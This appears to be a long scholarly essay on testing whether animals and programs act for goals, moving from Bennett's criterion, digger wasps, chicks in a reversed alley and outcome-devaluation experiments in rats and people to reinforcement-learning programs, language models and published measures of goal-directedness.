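The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who amended Charles Taylor's account of goals, proposed that we may explain an animal's behaviour by an end only if that end unites a class of acts that no single stimulus-response rule covers. If one such rule covers the same acts, or perhaps even if two or three do, he thinks we should prefer the mechanical explanation, because its concepts are more basic and apply more widely. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) gives the example of an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it picks up a trace of one chemical in the water. Mentioning food adds nothing to that rule, even though the movement may well bring the animal food.

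Suppose we think that another animal has the goal of escaping from leopards. Whenever it picks up a certain smell, it climbs the nearest tree. The smell normally comes from a leopard, and climbing normally takes the animal out of danger, so everything we have seen fits both a rule about smells and a goal of escaping. Bennett's advice is to vary the conditions, so that the animal sometimes gets other evidence of a leopard and sometimes needs a different movement to escape:

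| Situation | If the smell triggers climbing | If the animal is escaping from leopards |
|---|---|---|
| The smell, with an empty tree nearby | Climbs | Climbs |
| A leopard in plain view, but no smell | Does not climb | Climbs |
| The smell, and a leopard visible in the nearest tree | Climbs that tree | Runs or hides |

The last column assumes the animal has the information that the act would save it, either at once or after several trials in which it can learn new signs of leopards and new ways to escape. Bennett calls having such information "registration" and treats belief as a more developed form of it. An animal can also register something false, as when it flees from a spotted blanket. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, allows for such errors by asking whether the act would probably have worked in similar situations where the animal was right.

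Passing the test in the second row would not be conclusive, since the animal might have one rule for the smell and another for the sight of spots. In *How to read minds in behavior* (1991), Bennett imagines an animal that gives the same warning call in response to dozens of different signs of a predator. An experimenter might discover a faint smell or a high-pitched sound that was present every time, and then a single rule based on it would explain the calls. But if the signs have nothing in common except that they are evidence of a predator, we need to mention predators to describe when the animal calls.

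Variety in the signs is enough, so the call can be the same every time. In the reverse case, which Bennett calls "just magic", an animal would respond to one smell by climbing, running or digging, whichever was right, even though nothing else it could detect differed between the occasions. This could not happen, because the animal would have no way to choose correctly.

### Applying the rule to the wasp

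Three simple rules would produce the forty inspections. When the wasp has dragged the prey to the entrance, she goes in. If the prey is within reach when she comes out, she pulls it in. If it is further away, she drags it back to the entrance. Nothing in these rules is about intruders or a safe nest, so by Bennett's standard we shouldn't say that this wasp went in to make sure her burrow was safe. The visit may still have that function, if wasps that went in first left more descendants.

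To explain wasps that break off after a few trials, the rule needs only a small addition, which is that the tendency to go in weakens each time. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett still counts a rule with a few adjustable quantities as a single rule, which makes his standard hard to meet. Baerends found that *A. adriaansei* looks after several nests and visits each one without prey before deciding how much more to bring. When he changed the number of caterpillars in artificial plaster nests, the wasp changed how many she brought that day, and even the next. This is much more impressive than anything in the cricket experiments, but it might be explained by a rule that she hunts more when the nest holds less food.

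A wasp that Teschner watched on a steep slope is a better candidate for purposive action. Six times she dragged her caterpillar up to the burrow, turned round, and failed to grab it quickly enough. The seventh time she held it by the middle, pulled it up above the entrance, turned while braking it with her legs, and drew it in. One episode can't show that she regularly finds new methods like this for different obstacles. If she did, getting the caterpillar inside might be the only thing her movements had in common.

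A single failed trial has the same limits. It can show that, on that occasion, the act did not depend on the result the experimenter had in mind. But the experimenter may have had the wrong result in mind. If the purpose of another visit is to turn round, the visit is not a failure. One failure also does not show that the wasp's hunting or provisioning is equally rigid. Even in rats, some well-practised acts become habits that continue after their results have lost their value. The wasp may also have had no way to tell that another visit was useless, because an intruder could have slipped in while she was fetching the cricket.

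Bennett's advice about leopards suggests a fairer test. An experimenter could cover the burrow with a lid, in full view of the wasp, whenever she went to fetch her prey, and remove it when she returned. If she goes in to look for intruders, she should eventually stop repeating the visit, but resume it when the lid is left off or the entrance smells of a rival. If she goes in to turn round, the lid should make no difference.

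The original trial still convinces people, and NC State University's *Case Study* presents it as a clear illustration of innate behaviour. Keijzer suggests that the story appeals to people because the experimenter seems to control the wasp completely. In a 2003 experiment, moving shapes on a display stopped seeming alive to viewers who could start the display themselves. If Keijzer is right, being able to make an animal repeat itself may lead people to see it as a machine, whatever is going on inside it.

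### Whether purpose depends on the description

Bennett's rule seems to let us create or remove purposes by choosing our words. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, objects that one theorist's unifying concept is another's "inflationary shorthand for a mere disjunction of tropisms". A tropism is an automatic response to a stimulus. An animal may climb when it smells, sees or hears a leopard, and "it escapes from leopards" could be just shorthand for those three responses.

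Bennett can reply that what counts as one kind of stimulus depends on the animal's senses, not on our vocabulary. A dozen situations that look different to us may share a smell that the animal detects. He can also reply that if a single mechanism produces the behaviour, an explanation by ends is wrong even if nobody has discovered the mechanism.

He also requires the end to support predictions. Suppose Joe hates forty cities, each for a different reason, and all forty happen to divide their councils into wards. "Joe hates cities with wards" summarises these cases but gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next city with wards. An animal's various responses to leopards might likewise just happen to help it escape. If they evolved because they helped its ancestors to escape, or if the animal learns from experience, we can expect it to respond to signs of leopards that nobody has yet tested,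 such as fresh tracks. Dennett agrees that evolution or learning could justify such predictions. A list of the observed responses supports no prediction about tracks, so it differs in more than wording from the claim that the animal acts to escape leopards, and an experiment can provide evidence for one over the other.

Bennett's rule doesn't fix how many stimulus-response rules are too many. He accepts that purpose is a matter of degree, strong when an end unites thousands of mechanisms and "so-so" in intermediate cases. It is also unclear how to apply the rule if all the signs of a leopard act on one circuit in the animal's brain. That circuit would be a single mechanism in one sense, but it would be odd if finding it showed that the animal had never been escaping from leopards. Bennett suggests elsewhere that shared inner machinery may even be necessary for thought. So it seems best to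 apply his rule only to what the animal senses and how it moves, not to what happens in between.

Even then, the rule and a means-end test can give different results. Bennett imagines "behaviorally frozen" animals, born with a vast number of responses that all serve one end, but unable to drop any that begin to do harm. By his rule they have a goal, because no small set of stimulus-response rules covers what they do. Yet if an experimenter reversed the effect of one response, they would keep making that response. Bennett is willing to bet that no such animals exist, because so much complexity would be unlikely to evolve without some ability to learn.

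## The chick that chases its food away and the rat that presses a lever

Bennett's bet was about animals whose every response is frozen. An animal that learns well in other ways may still have one frozen response, and walking towards food seems to be one in young chicks. The psychologist Wayne Hershberger discovered this by reversing the effect of walking. In *An approach through the looking-glass* (1986), he compared his apparatus to the looking-glass room in Lewis Carroll's story, where Alice can reach things only by walking the other way.

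His 40 cockerel chicks were four days old when training began. They lived in small cages inside a box that was dark for all but five minutes of each hour, so they had hardly walked anywhere. Once they had learned to eat from a cup in a narrow alley, each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, always after a night without food. Photocells followed the chick's shadow along the alley, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks the cup moved twice as far as they did, and for the other 20 it moved half as far. In each group, half the chicks saw only the cup move. The others stood inside a long, floorless box that carried the cup, so all their visible surroundings moved.

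Suppose the cup starts 10 centimetres to the chick's right and moves twice as far as the chick in the same direction. If the chick walks 4 centimetres to the right, the cup moves 8 and the gap grows to 14. If the chick walks 4 centimetres to the left, the cup moves 8 to the left and the gap shrinks to 6. The chick reaches the cup after walking 10 centimetres to the left. The control chicks also had to deal with a moving cup, but theirs moved only half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it. From the same starting distance, walking 4 centimetres towards the cup reduces the gap from 10 to 8, and the chick reaches the food after 20.

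A chick failed a trial if it did not reach the cup within a minute. Each chick began 7.6 centimetres from the cup and moved to a more distant starting point only after four successes in a row.

| What moved with the chick | How far it moved | Trials on which the chick reached the food | Average time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the visible surroundings | Twice as far | 22% | 52 seconds |
| The cup only | Twice as far | 35% | 48 seconds |
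| All the visible surroundings | Half as far | 94% | 10 seconds |
| The cup only | Half as far | 99% | 4 seconds |

The chicks that failed were not sluggish, and some ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. On the last day, Hershberger switched the motor off and gave every chick ten more trials with a cup that stayed still. All four groups reached it on 96 to 100 per cent of trials. If the reversed chicks had learned a general rule of walking away from the cup, they should have walked away from it at first in the normal alley too.

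Some of them found ways round the problem. When only the cup moved, a piece of glittering tape on the wall marked the place where chick and cup would meet. The chicks learned to walk to the tape, turn and eat, and their success rate rose. With more practice, however, they began to turn towards the cup too early and chase it away, and their success rate fell. Some would walk away from the cup, pecking at the wall, and then suddenly lunge at the cup.

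Chick No. 3, whose surroundings all moved, did much better than the rest of his group. He stood sideways in the alley with his neck stretched up, looking at the wall above the cup, and sidestepped until the tape there was directly in front of him. Then he lowered his head and ate. He succeeded on 54 of his last 60 trials, which is about a quarter of all the successes in his group of ten. If he lowered his head too soon, he chased the cup like the others but gave up sooner. Chick No. 6 moved similarly, but the cup hit him several times and he became afraid of it. He could not escape it, because when he ran, it followed at twice his speed.

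### Two readings of the chase

Hershberger designed the experiment to test William Powers's theory that organisms act to bring what they perceive closer to what they intend to perceive. On this theory, a chick that wants to approach a cup intends to see the cup grow larger, and the difference between that and what it sees makes it run. In the reversed alley, each step makes the cup look smaller, so the chick keeps running, like the torpedo with its connections crossed.

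Hershberger concluded that a chick can choose what to approach but not the movements that will get it there. He accepted that a system able to reorganise itself could, in principle, correct the reversal, as a torpedo could if it changed its steering whenever its error grew, but he saw no such correction in ten days. Even Chick No. 3 had changed how it went about the task but still responded to the sight of the cup in the same way.

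In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson drew a different lesson from the chicks. They argued that we should explain an animal's action by belief and desire only if experiments show that the action depends on both a belief that it causes the outcome and a desire for that outcome. The chicks' approach fails the belief requirement, because they kept walking towards the cup even though this drove the food away.

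Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that a chick which gets food on about 30 per cent of trials might reasonably go on believing that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, answered with a record of one pigeon's behaviour over 40 trials. The pigeon had learned that a small visual signal predicted food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then arranged that any peck would cancel the food. Without food, the signal lost its attraction and the pigeon stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice. If knowledge of what pecking did had guided the pigeon, getting food by holding back should have encouraged it to keep holding back, but each time the food led it to peck again.

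This record covers one bird, but Heyes and Dickinson report that such cycles often continue indefinitely. The objection is also weak for the chicks, because they usually reached the food by walking away from it. Approaching the cup got them only an occasional beakful as it retreated, so their successes gave them little reason to believe that approaching worked. The chicks that learned to use the tape and then got worse resemble the pigeon, although Hershberger explained their decline by a conflict between going to the tape and going to the cup.

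Hershberger calls the chick's behaviour intentional because it uses feedback to try to achieve a perception, while Heyes and Dickinson reserve that word for action based on a belief about what the act will do. On both readings, the chick's ordinary approach fails the reversed-effect test. Chick No. 3's sidestepping is more promising, since he learned it in an alley where it worked. But a reward might strengthen a movement without the animal learning what the movement leads to. To find out, Hershberger would have had to make the food worthless to the chick and see whether he kept sidestepping.

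### Spoiling the food

Psychologists have done this with rats that press a lever. Lever pressing is a better choice than walking towards food, because animals may have special mechanisms for finding their way and for approaching food that operate regardless of the effect of approaching. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give this as one reason researchers moved away from mazes.

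The procedure is called outcome devaluation. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then takes the lever away, lets the rat eat some pellets and injects it with lithium chloride. The injection makes the rat feel sick, and it comes to dislike the pellets. Rats in a control group get the same pellets and the same injection, but on separate days, so they still like the pellets. Finally, the experimenter gives both groups the lever again and counts their presses.

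During this last stage, pressing produces no pellets. If it did, a rat that disliked them might press, taste one and then press less often, even if it had never known what the lever was for. Without pellets, the nausea can affect pressing only through what the rat learned earlier. Bouton (2021) explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that a rat that presses less from the start must have learned that pressing produces this pellet, and its pressing must depend on whether it currently values the pellet. Both groups will eventually slow down because no food comes, so the evidence is the difference between them.

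Christopher Adams and Dickinson reported such a result in 1981. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, describe how the rats earned one food by pressing and received a second food without pressing. The experimenters then made some rats averse to the earned food and others averse to the free food. Rats averse to the earned food pressed significantly less than those averse to the free food. Both groups had been ill after eating a food they knew from the box, so illness alone can't explain the difference, and the rats had learned which food came from pressing.

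The value of an outcome can also rise. Dolan and Dayan describe rats that learned to press a lever when they were thirsty but not short of salt. Some earned water and others a salty solution. When the experimenters later deprived both groups of salt and let them press without reward, the rats that had earned the salty solution pressed more. They hadn't needed salt when they learned to press for it, so past reward from the salt can't explain the difference.

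The rat also needs a way to discover the new value, just as Bennett's hungry animal needs information about what its acts lead to. Heyes and Dickinson describe rats that learned to work for a sugar solution while hungry and were then made thirsty. The rats' behaviour changed only if they had previously had a chance to drink the solution and eat food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who left out that experience might have concluded that the rats did not care about the outcome, when they had not yet learned what it was worth to a thirsty rat.

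### Making the press unnecessary

Contingency degradation tests the other half of Heyes and Dickinson's requirement, the belief that the act causes the outcome. The experimenter leaves the food as attractive as before but makes it no longer depend on the press. Suppose each press has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a pellet. The experimenter now also delivers a pellet with the same probability in each second when the rat doesn't press. Food follows a press as often as before, but the rat would get just as much without pressing.

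*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) reports that rats respond to this change by pressing less. If food following a press were enough to keep a rat pressing, the rate should not have fallen. But the drop could also occur because free pellets make a rat less hungry. A more careful experiment would use two acts that earn different foods, such as pressing a lever for pellets and pulling a chain for sugar solution. If the experimenter then gave away only pellets, a rat that knew which act produced which food should reduce its pressing more than its pulling.

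### A stored value and a computed one

Dolan and Dayan describe two ways an animal or a program can decide what to do. In model-free control, it stores a value for each act and adjusts that value after each result. In model-based control, it uses what it knows about its surroundings to predict where an act will lead, and evaluates the predicted outcome according to its present needs. They associate model-free control with habits and model-based control with goal-directed action.

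For example, suppose a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat, every press produces one, and the only other thing to do is groom, which is worth 2. A rat that stores values might adjust the value of pressing after each press by the rule

new value = old value + 0.1 × (result − old value).

Starting from zero, the value of pressing rises to 1 after one pellet, 1.9 after two and about 9.9 after 50. The experimenter then makes the rat sick after it has eaten some pellets away from the lever, so that a pellet is now worth −5. The rat has not pressed since, so the stored value of pressing is still 9.9. A rat that computes the value reasons, in effect, that pressing gives a pellet and a pellet is worth −5, so pressing is worth −5. If each rat chooses whichever act has the higher value, they will behave like this:

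| How the rat values pressing | Value before the nausea | Value on return to the lever | Presses before it grooms instead, if no pellets come | Presses before it grooms instead, if spoiled pellets come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 9.9 | 9.9 | 16 | 8 |
| Computed | 10 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns show why the test has to take place without food. When no pellets come, a rat that relies on a stored value makes 16 presses whether or not the pellets have been spoiled. If pellets did come, it would stop after eight spoiled ones but keep pressing indefinitely for good ones. An experimenter who looked only at total presses could mistake that difference for knowledge of what pressing leads to.

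A rat that relies only on stored values adapts much better when the experimenter changes the means instead of the end. If free pellets arrive while the rat is grooming, the stored value of grooming rises until pressing has no advantage. Given enough time, the rat could therefore pass a test of contingency degradation. It could likewise learn to choose the other direction on the icy floor in *Discovering Agents*, so it would count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. Outcome devaluation tested without food is stricter, because the animal can't relearn the value of the act by trying it.

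An animal can use a stored value at once, whereas it would have to consider 1,024 sequences to look ahead over ten successive choices between two acts. But the stored value may be out of date.

### How the same press comes to fail

In 1982 Adams gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before spoiling the pellets. According to Klossek and colleagues, the rats with 100 pressed less for the spoiled pellets, but those with 500 pressed as much as rats whose pellets were still good. The same act, with the same usual result, passed the changed-value test after short training but failed it after long training. Psychologists call an act that fails this test a habit, and explain it as a learned stimulus-response rule, a direct link from the situation to the movement.

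Repetition alone doesn't always produce a habit. Bouton reports that around 360 rewarded presses can produce one when a rat is free to press throughout a long session. In another of his laboratory's experiments, pressing produced pellets only while a 30-second tone was on, and rats were still sensitive to the value of the pellets after about 1,054 rewarded presses. Only about half the tones brought a pellet. When every tone brought at least one and the total number of rewards stayed the same, the rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that a rat stops paying attention to what it is doing once the result is predictable.

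An older explanation, which Dickinson developed, is based on how closely the amount of food follows the amount of pressing. Early in training, a rat that presses more usually gets more food. Later it presses steadily and food arrives steadily, so it seldom experiences what happens when it doesn't press, and its knowledge that food depends on pressing weakens. This would explain why rats that can choose between two acts with different rewards often remain sensitive to the value of those rewards even after long training, since each time they do one act, they find out what happens when they don't do the other.

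Klossek and colleagues tested the importance of choice with 42 children aged three and four. Touching one butterfly on a screen played clips from one cartoon, and touching another played clips from a second. Half the children always saw both butterflies, and the others saw only one at a time. Each child saw about ten clips of each cartoon. The experimenters then showed three clips from one cartoon five times, to make the child tired of it, and let the child touch either butterfly for a minute with no clips playing. The children who had been able to choose preferred the butterfly that had played the other cartoon. The rest showed no such preference, although they had seen just as many clips. Twenty clips is very little practice for a habit, so whether the children had practised choosing mattered more here than how much they had practised.

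The rat's knowledge seems to survive the formation of a habit. Bouton reports that a rat may become sensitive to the value of the pellets again after it is moved to a different box or gets an unexpected reward. Dolan and Dayan describe how damage to the prelimbic part of a rat's frontal cortex makes pressing insensitive to the value of the food even after short training, while damage to the nearby infralimbic part leaves it sensitive even after long training. If practice simply replaced the knowledge with a habit, it would be hard to explain why infralimbic damage keeps that knowledge in use.

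A failed test is therefore evidence about an act at a particular stage of training and in a particular place. The same animal might later perform the same act to achieve a goal.

### Whether the failures are real

Researchers have found it difficult to produce the same change in people. In a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, 31 people learned to press keys for two snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they were full. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing. This was still the only published demonstration of its kind when *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits by extra training.

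Two of the attempts closely followed Tricomi's procedure. Another used a game in which people had to hold back responses that no longer earned anything, and the remaining two trained people to avoid something unpleasant. In one of these, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal when a signal warned of a shock to the wrist. One group had two practice trials for each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students. A student acting from habit should have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist, but longer training did not make this more likely. In all five experiments, de Wit and colleagues used at least 24 people per group, compared with 15 or 16 in the original study.

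These failures show that a standard test for habits in people may not detect them, but not that people lack habits. Thirty-three trials are few compared with years of locking the same front door, and a person with time to think can suppress a habit. In other experiments, people made well-practised but outdated responses when they had to answer very quickly, and correct ones when they had longer.

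Two later attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment also found no effect of longer training. But in both, most people barely changed their responses after eating one of the snacks, even when they had trained for only a day. The experimenters suggested that the task produced habits so quickly that further training could add nothing. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, proposed instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. Someone who is full may still want to take the food home, or may think earning more counts as doing well.

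To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth real money. After training, they told participants that gold would now reduce their earnings. Of the 107 people analysed, 71 (66 per cent) clearly pressed less for the outcome that now lost them money. Most of the other 36 also changed their responses in that direction, but by less. The proportion who clearly changed was higher after three days of training (40 out of 52) than after one (31 out of 55). One would expect it to be lower if training had built up a habit.

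People who still rated the spoiled outcome as fairly pleasant changed their pressing less. The correlation between the ratings and the change in pressing was 0.32, compared with 0.20 and 0.28 in the data from the two earlier studies. These correlations are modest, so weak devaluation probably explains only some of the failures. But it can make an act look like a habit when the person is still pursuing something they want. A fall in a group's average rating doesn't show that the procedure worked on everyone.

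An earlier experiment, described in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019), points the same way. People earned red and yellow lemonade by pressing keys, and symbols they associated with one of the drinks made them press more for it. The experimenters then gave one lemonade a nasty taste. When people had to drink what they earned after each block of trials, the symbol for the nasty lemonade stopped having this effect. When they could take the lemonade away in bottles, the symbol lost its effect at first but regained it in the second block. Whether the response seemed automatic depended on how much the bad taste mattered to them.

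The same doubt applies to rats, though less strongly. Adams's rats with 500 rewarded presses had eaten five times as many harmless pellets as those with 100, so they may have been harder to put off the pellets. Experimenters can check this by offering the pellets directly, and Bouton says that a rat pressing out of habit would refuse them. The brain damage studies also support a distinction between the two kinds of pressing, since weak nausea would not explain why damage to two neighbouring areas had opposite effects. But Eder and Dignath point out that many rats stay sensitive to value after long training, and that the few presses they still make for a spoiled food need not come from habit. The rat may be checking whether the lever still works, or may not dislike the food completely.

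### Insects and other simpler animals

There is much less evidence from simpler animals. Hershberger cites a 1950 study by Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt that found the same runaway behaviour in insects, and other studies that found it in fish and amphibians. The animals kept making movements that increased an error, so they failed a reversed-effect test. But Hershberger does not consider the results fully convincing, because the experimenters had altered the animals' bodies and the movements were reflexes. The results don't show whether an insect would persist with an act it had learned.

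The closest thing to a changed-value test on an insect in the older literature is Fabre's experiment with a digger wasp. He removed the prey and egg from her burrow, and she then carefully sealed it. However, the wasp had not learned to seal burrows for a reward, and Fabre had no comparison group. Adler's bacteria swam towards a sugar they could not use, but their response was also unlearned. In all these cases, the response might have evolved without the individual knowing what it achieves.

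A fair test for an insect could follow the procedure for rats. An experimenter might train bees to push a red disc for sugar water with one scent and a blue disc for sugar water with another, then mix something bitter into one of the drinks and serve it well away from the discs. The bees would then return to the discs with no drink available. A bee that knew which drink each push produced should avoid the disc that used to give the spoiled one. If it pushed both equally, the experimenter would need to check that it disliked the bitter drink, had not practised for too long and could tell the discs apart.

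### Whether passing requires a representation of the outcome

When a rat begins the test without food, it has not pressed the lever since the pellets made it ill. Its pressing can reflect the illness only if something in the rat links pressing with this kind of pellet, and something else links the pellet with being sick. A single stored value for pressing can't connect the two. In that limited sense, passing the test requires a representation of the outcome, an inner state that stands for the pellet when the pellet isn't there.

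A system can pass a changed-value test without one if the change in value acts on the system during the test. *Azospirillum* leaves a chemical it can no longer use because its energy production is falling at that moment. The rat has to combine what it learned about the lever with what it learned about the food at a different time and place. The evidence therefore depends on keeping three stages separate: learning the act, spoiling the outcome and testing the act. An experimenter who made a reward useless but kept delivering it during the test would learn less.

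Failing the test doesn't show that the representation is missing. Adams suggested that rats at first represent the taste and smell of the pellet, but after long training may represent only that something good is coming. Nausea would then not affect pressing, because the rat has learned to dislike a particular taste, which it no longer represents when it presses. Peter Holland proposed that rats that earn several different foods keep more detailed representations because they need to tell the foods apart. Klossek and colleagues' results with children count against this as a full explanation, because both groups earned clips from two cartoons but only the children who had a choice were sensitive to the change in value.

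Representing the outcome is also not enough to pass the test. Eder and Dignath describe rats that had learned that a signal predicted a certain food, and had separately learned an act that earned the same food. After the experimenters paired the food with a toxin, the rats worked less for it, but the signal still made them work harder than they did without it. One explanation is that the signal calls up a representation of the food, which prompts the act that used to produce it, whether or not the food is still good. If so, the same rat in the same session adjusts its general rate of work to the food's value but ignores that value when it responds to the signal.

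*Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* quotes a 2016 definition by Dickinson that requires representations of both the causal link between act and outcome and the outcome's present value, which together make the action rational. Outcome devaluation may not establish all of this. Mannella and colleagues propose that the brain learns links running from outcomes to acts, so that choosing a food as a goal calls up the act that obtains it. A rat that no longer wants the pellet doesn't choose it as a goal, so the lever press is never called up. Such a rat would pass the devaluation test without first predicting what would happen if it pressed.

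Heyes and Dickinson accept that their tests can miss intentional states. Allen and Bekoff had suggested that a predator's mental image of its prey, or a bee's map of its surroundings, might be about something even if the behaviour it caused failed the tests. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone could tell such a state from one that is about nothing, unless it guided behaviour that made sense given what it represented. They thought that showing the behaviour was well adapted would not help, because evolution makes unthinking behaviour look rational in natural conditions. This is a good reason to test animals in unnatural conditions, but a weaker reason to deny that an animal has a map, since the new routes it takes can be evidence of one without a lever-pressing test.

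An animal can pass the test without knowing why it acts. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, gives the example of someone who runs when they realise the last bus is about to leave. If they miss it by a wide margin, they may be unable to say whether they ran to get there in time or to make the driver see them and wait. They were still running for the bus, and Butterfill thinks there could still have been a particular reason why they ran. He distinguishes such actions from those people do partly because they are aware of their reasons, and he groups the purposive actions of rats, dogs and infants with running for the bus. A rat that stops pressing a lever for a spoiled pellet is responding to a good reason to stop, but the test doesn't require it to recognise that reason as a reason.

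## Game-playing programs and language models

Engineers also train programs with rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. The program tries moves in a game, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers that determine its choices (its weights) so that it makes rewarded moves more often. Once the program plays well enough, the engineers usually stop adjusting the weights. The program still responds to what is on the screen, but the results of its moves no longer change how it responds.

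In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a game-playing program that was trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of the right output for the wrong reason, because the program had learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. If someone moves the coin after training ends, such a program may run straight past it. If the engineers had moved the coin during training, running past it would have earned no reward, and training would have produced a different program.

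For this reason Kenton and colleagues count the process of training by reward as an agent, but in general not the frozen program it produces. If the program's actions had led to something else, training would have produced a different policy, but the frozen program keeps the policy it has. This matches their verdict on the thermostat and its designers, except that an automatic procedure now does most of the designers' work. The frozen program's skill doesn't affect the verdict. A frozen chess program might beat every human player, but if the rules changed so that the checkmated player won, it would still play to give checkmate.

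The words "in general" leave room for exceptions. Suppose a program plays the mouse's game on the icy floor, with a record of its earlier choices and where each one took it as part of its input, and that it trained on many floors, some of which sent it the way it chose and some the opposite way. After the engineers freeze its weights, it could still start choosing left once its record showed that choosing right kept taking it left. That would be a change in how it chooses a direction from one round to the next, which is the kind of change Kenton and colleagues look for.

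### Adapting within a conversation

A language model is a program that continues a text one piece at a time, with each piece depending on all the text so far. Developers first train it to predict human-written text, then often train it further by reward. Its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Even so, if a user asks it to control the heating and later mentions that a botched repair has made the heater cool the room, a capable model will stop switching the heater on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues remark that it is easy to tell people about a change in what their actions do, because people understand language, and the same is true of a language model.

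Whether the model has changed its policy depends on what counts as the policy, as it did for the thermostat that could swap its own settings. The user's message changes how the model deals with the heater, but not the rule that turns any possible text into the next piece of text. For a comparison with people, it is more useful to look at how the model deals with the heater, since a person's general way of learning from what they hear may not change over an afternoon either. The verdict on frozen programs therefore doesn't settle the matter for a language model in the middle of a conversation. But the change lasts only as long as the model has the message. In a new conversation, it will use the heater in the old way unless someone tells it again or gives it notes.

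### The intentional stance

Dennett, who discussed the digger wasp, proposed another way to decide when to attribute goals. Someone playing against a chess computer could in theory predict its next move from its circuits or its program, but it is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and will make the best move it can find. Dennett called this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. He held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, without first having to find a goal inside it.

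By this standard the frozen chess program has the goal of winning, as long as nobody changes the rules. If someone changes them so that the checkmated player wins, the prediction that the program will try to win will be wrong. Similarly, assuming that the digger wasp wants a safe nest predicts her behavior well until someone interferes. A means-end test therefore shows how far the intentional stance can be trusted, by checking its predictions in unusual circumstances.

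### How much a goal helps to predict

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea. They measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Assuming that the mouse wants the cheese isn't enough to predict how reliably it will go there, so they consider every level of success it might have. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, to avoid assuming anything else about the mouse. Because the mouse has only two directions to choose from, each level gives a prediction of the form "it goes towards the cheese with probability q".

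They score a prediction by the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did. For q = 0.8 the score is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Someone who assumes chance gives each direction a probability of 0.5 and scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The measure is the difference between these scores, which is 0.19. Other values of q do worse with this mouse:

| Predicted probability of going towards the cheese | Average score | Gain over chance |
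|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | −0.54 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | −0.93 | −0.24 |

The last prediction does worse than chance because it gives almost no probability to the mouse's frequent mistakes. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two directions.

The score measures evidence. If the mouse makes ten choices and goes to the cheese eight times, its behaviour is about seven times as probable under the best cheese-seeking prediction as under chance. A longer task can provide more evidence and so a higher score. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its record would be just as unlikely by chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. If a mouse's movements had no effect on whether it got the cheese, the score would be zero.

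They also tried the measure on programs that crossed a small grid to reach a goal while wind blew them towards a cliff. When the programs made more of their moves at random, the score fell towards zero. When the goal grew from one square to four, the best program's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But when they searched for the goal that best predicted the program's behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The program was heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one described its behaviour better. The difference between the scores for the two goals reflects Scheffler's problem of multiple goals.

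### Limits of the score

The result depends on which outcomes the experimenter considers. If they include the system's own actions, any program that always responds in the same way to the same input gets the highest score, because one can describe its goal as doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little. If the experimenter leaves out the outcome that a system is really pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low, so a low score is only a lack of evidence for a goal. The calculation also requires running other policies in the same surroundings, and may be impractical for large problems.

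A more serious limit is that the score describes behaviour only in the circumstances the experimenter has sampled. While the coin stays at the right-hand end, a program that runs to the right gets the same score for coin-seeking as one that looks for the coin. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish true goals from goals that merely correlate with them, but they leave this for later work. Until someone does it, the frozen mouse that always goes to visible cheese gets the top score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure but does not count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test.

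### Ability and effort

A low score may also mean that a system can't do the task. A weak chess program may try as hard as it can to win and still play almost at random. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

score = (achieved − chance) / (attainable − chance).

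Suppose random choices would earn 20 points on a task, and a model capable of earning 80 earns 65. Its score is (65 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 0.75. A model that could earn only 50 points and did so would score 1, although it did worse on the task.

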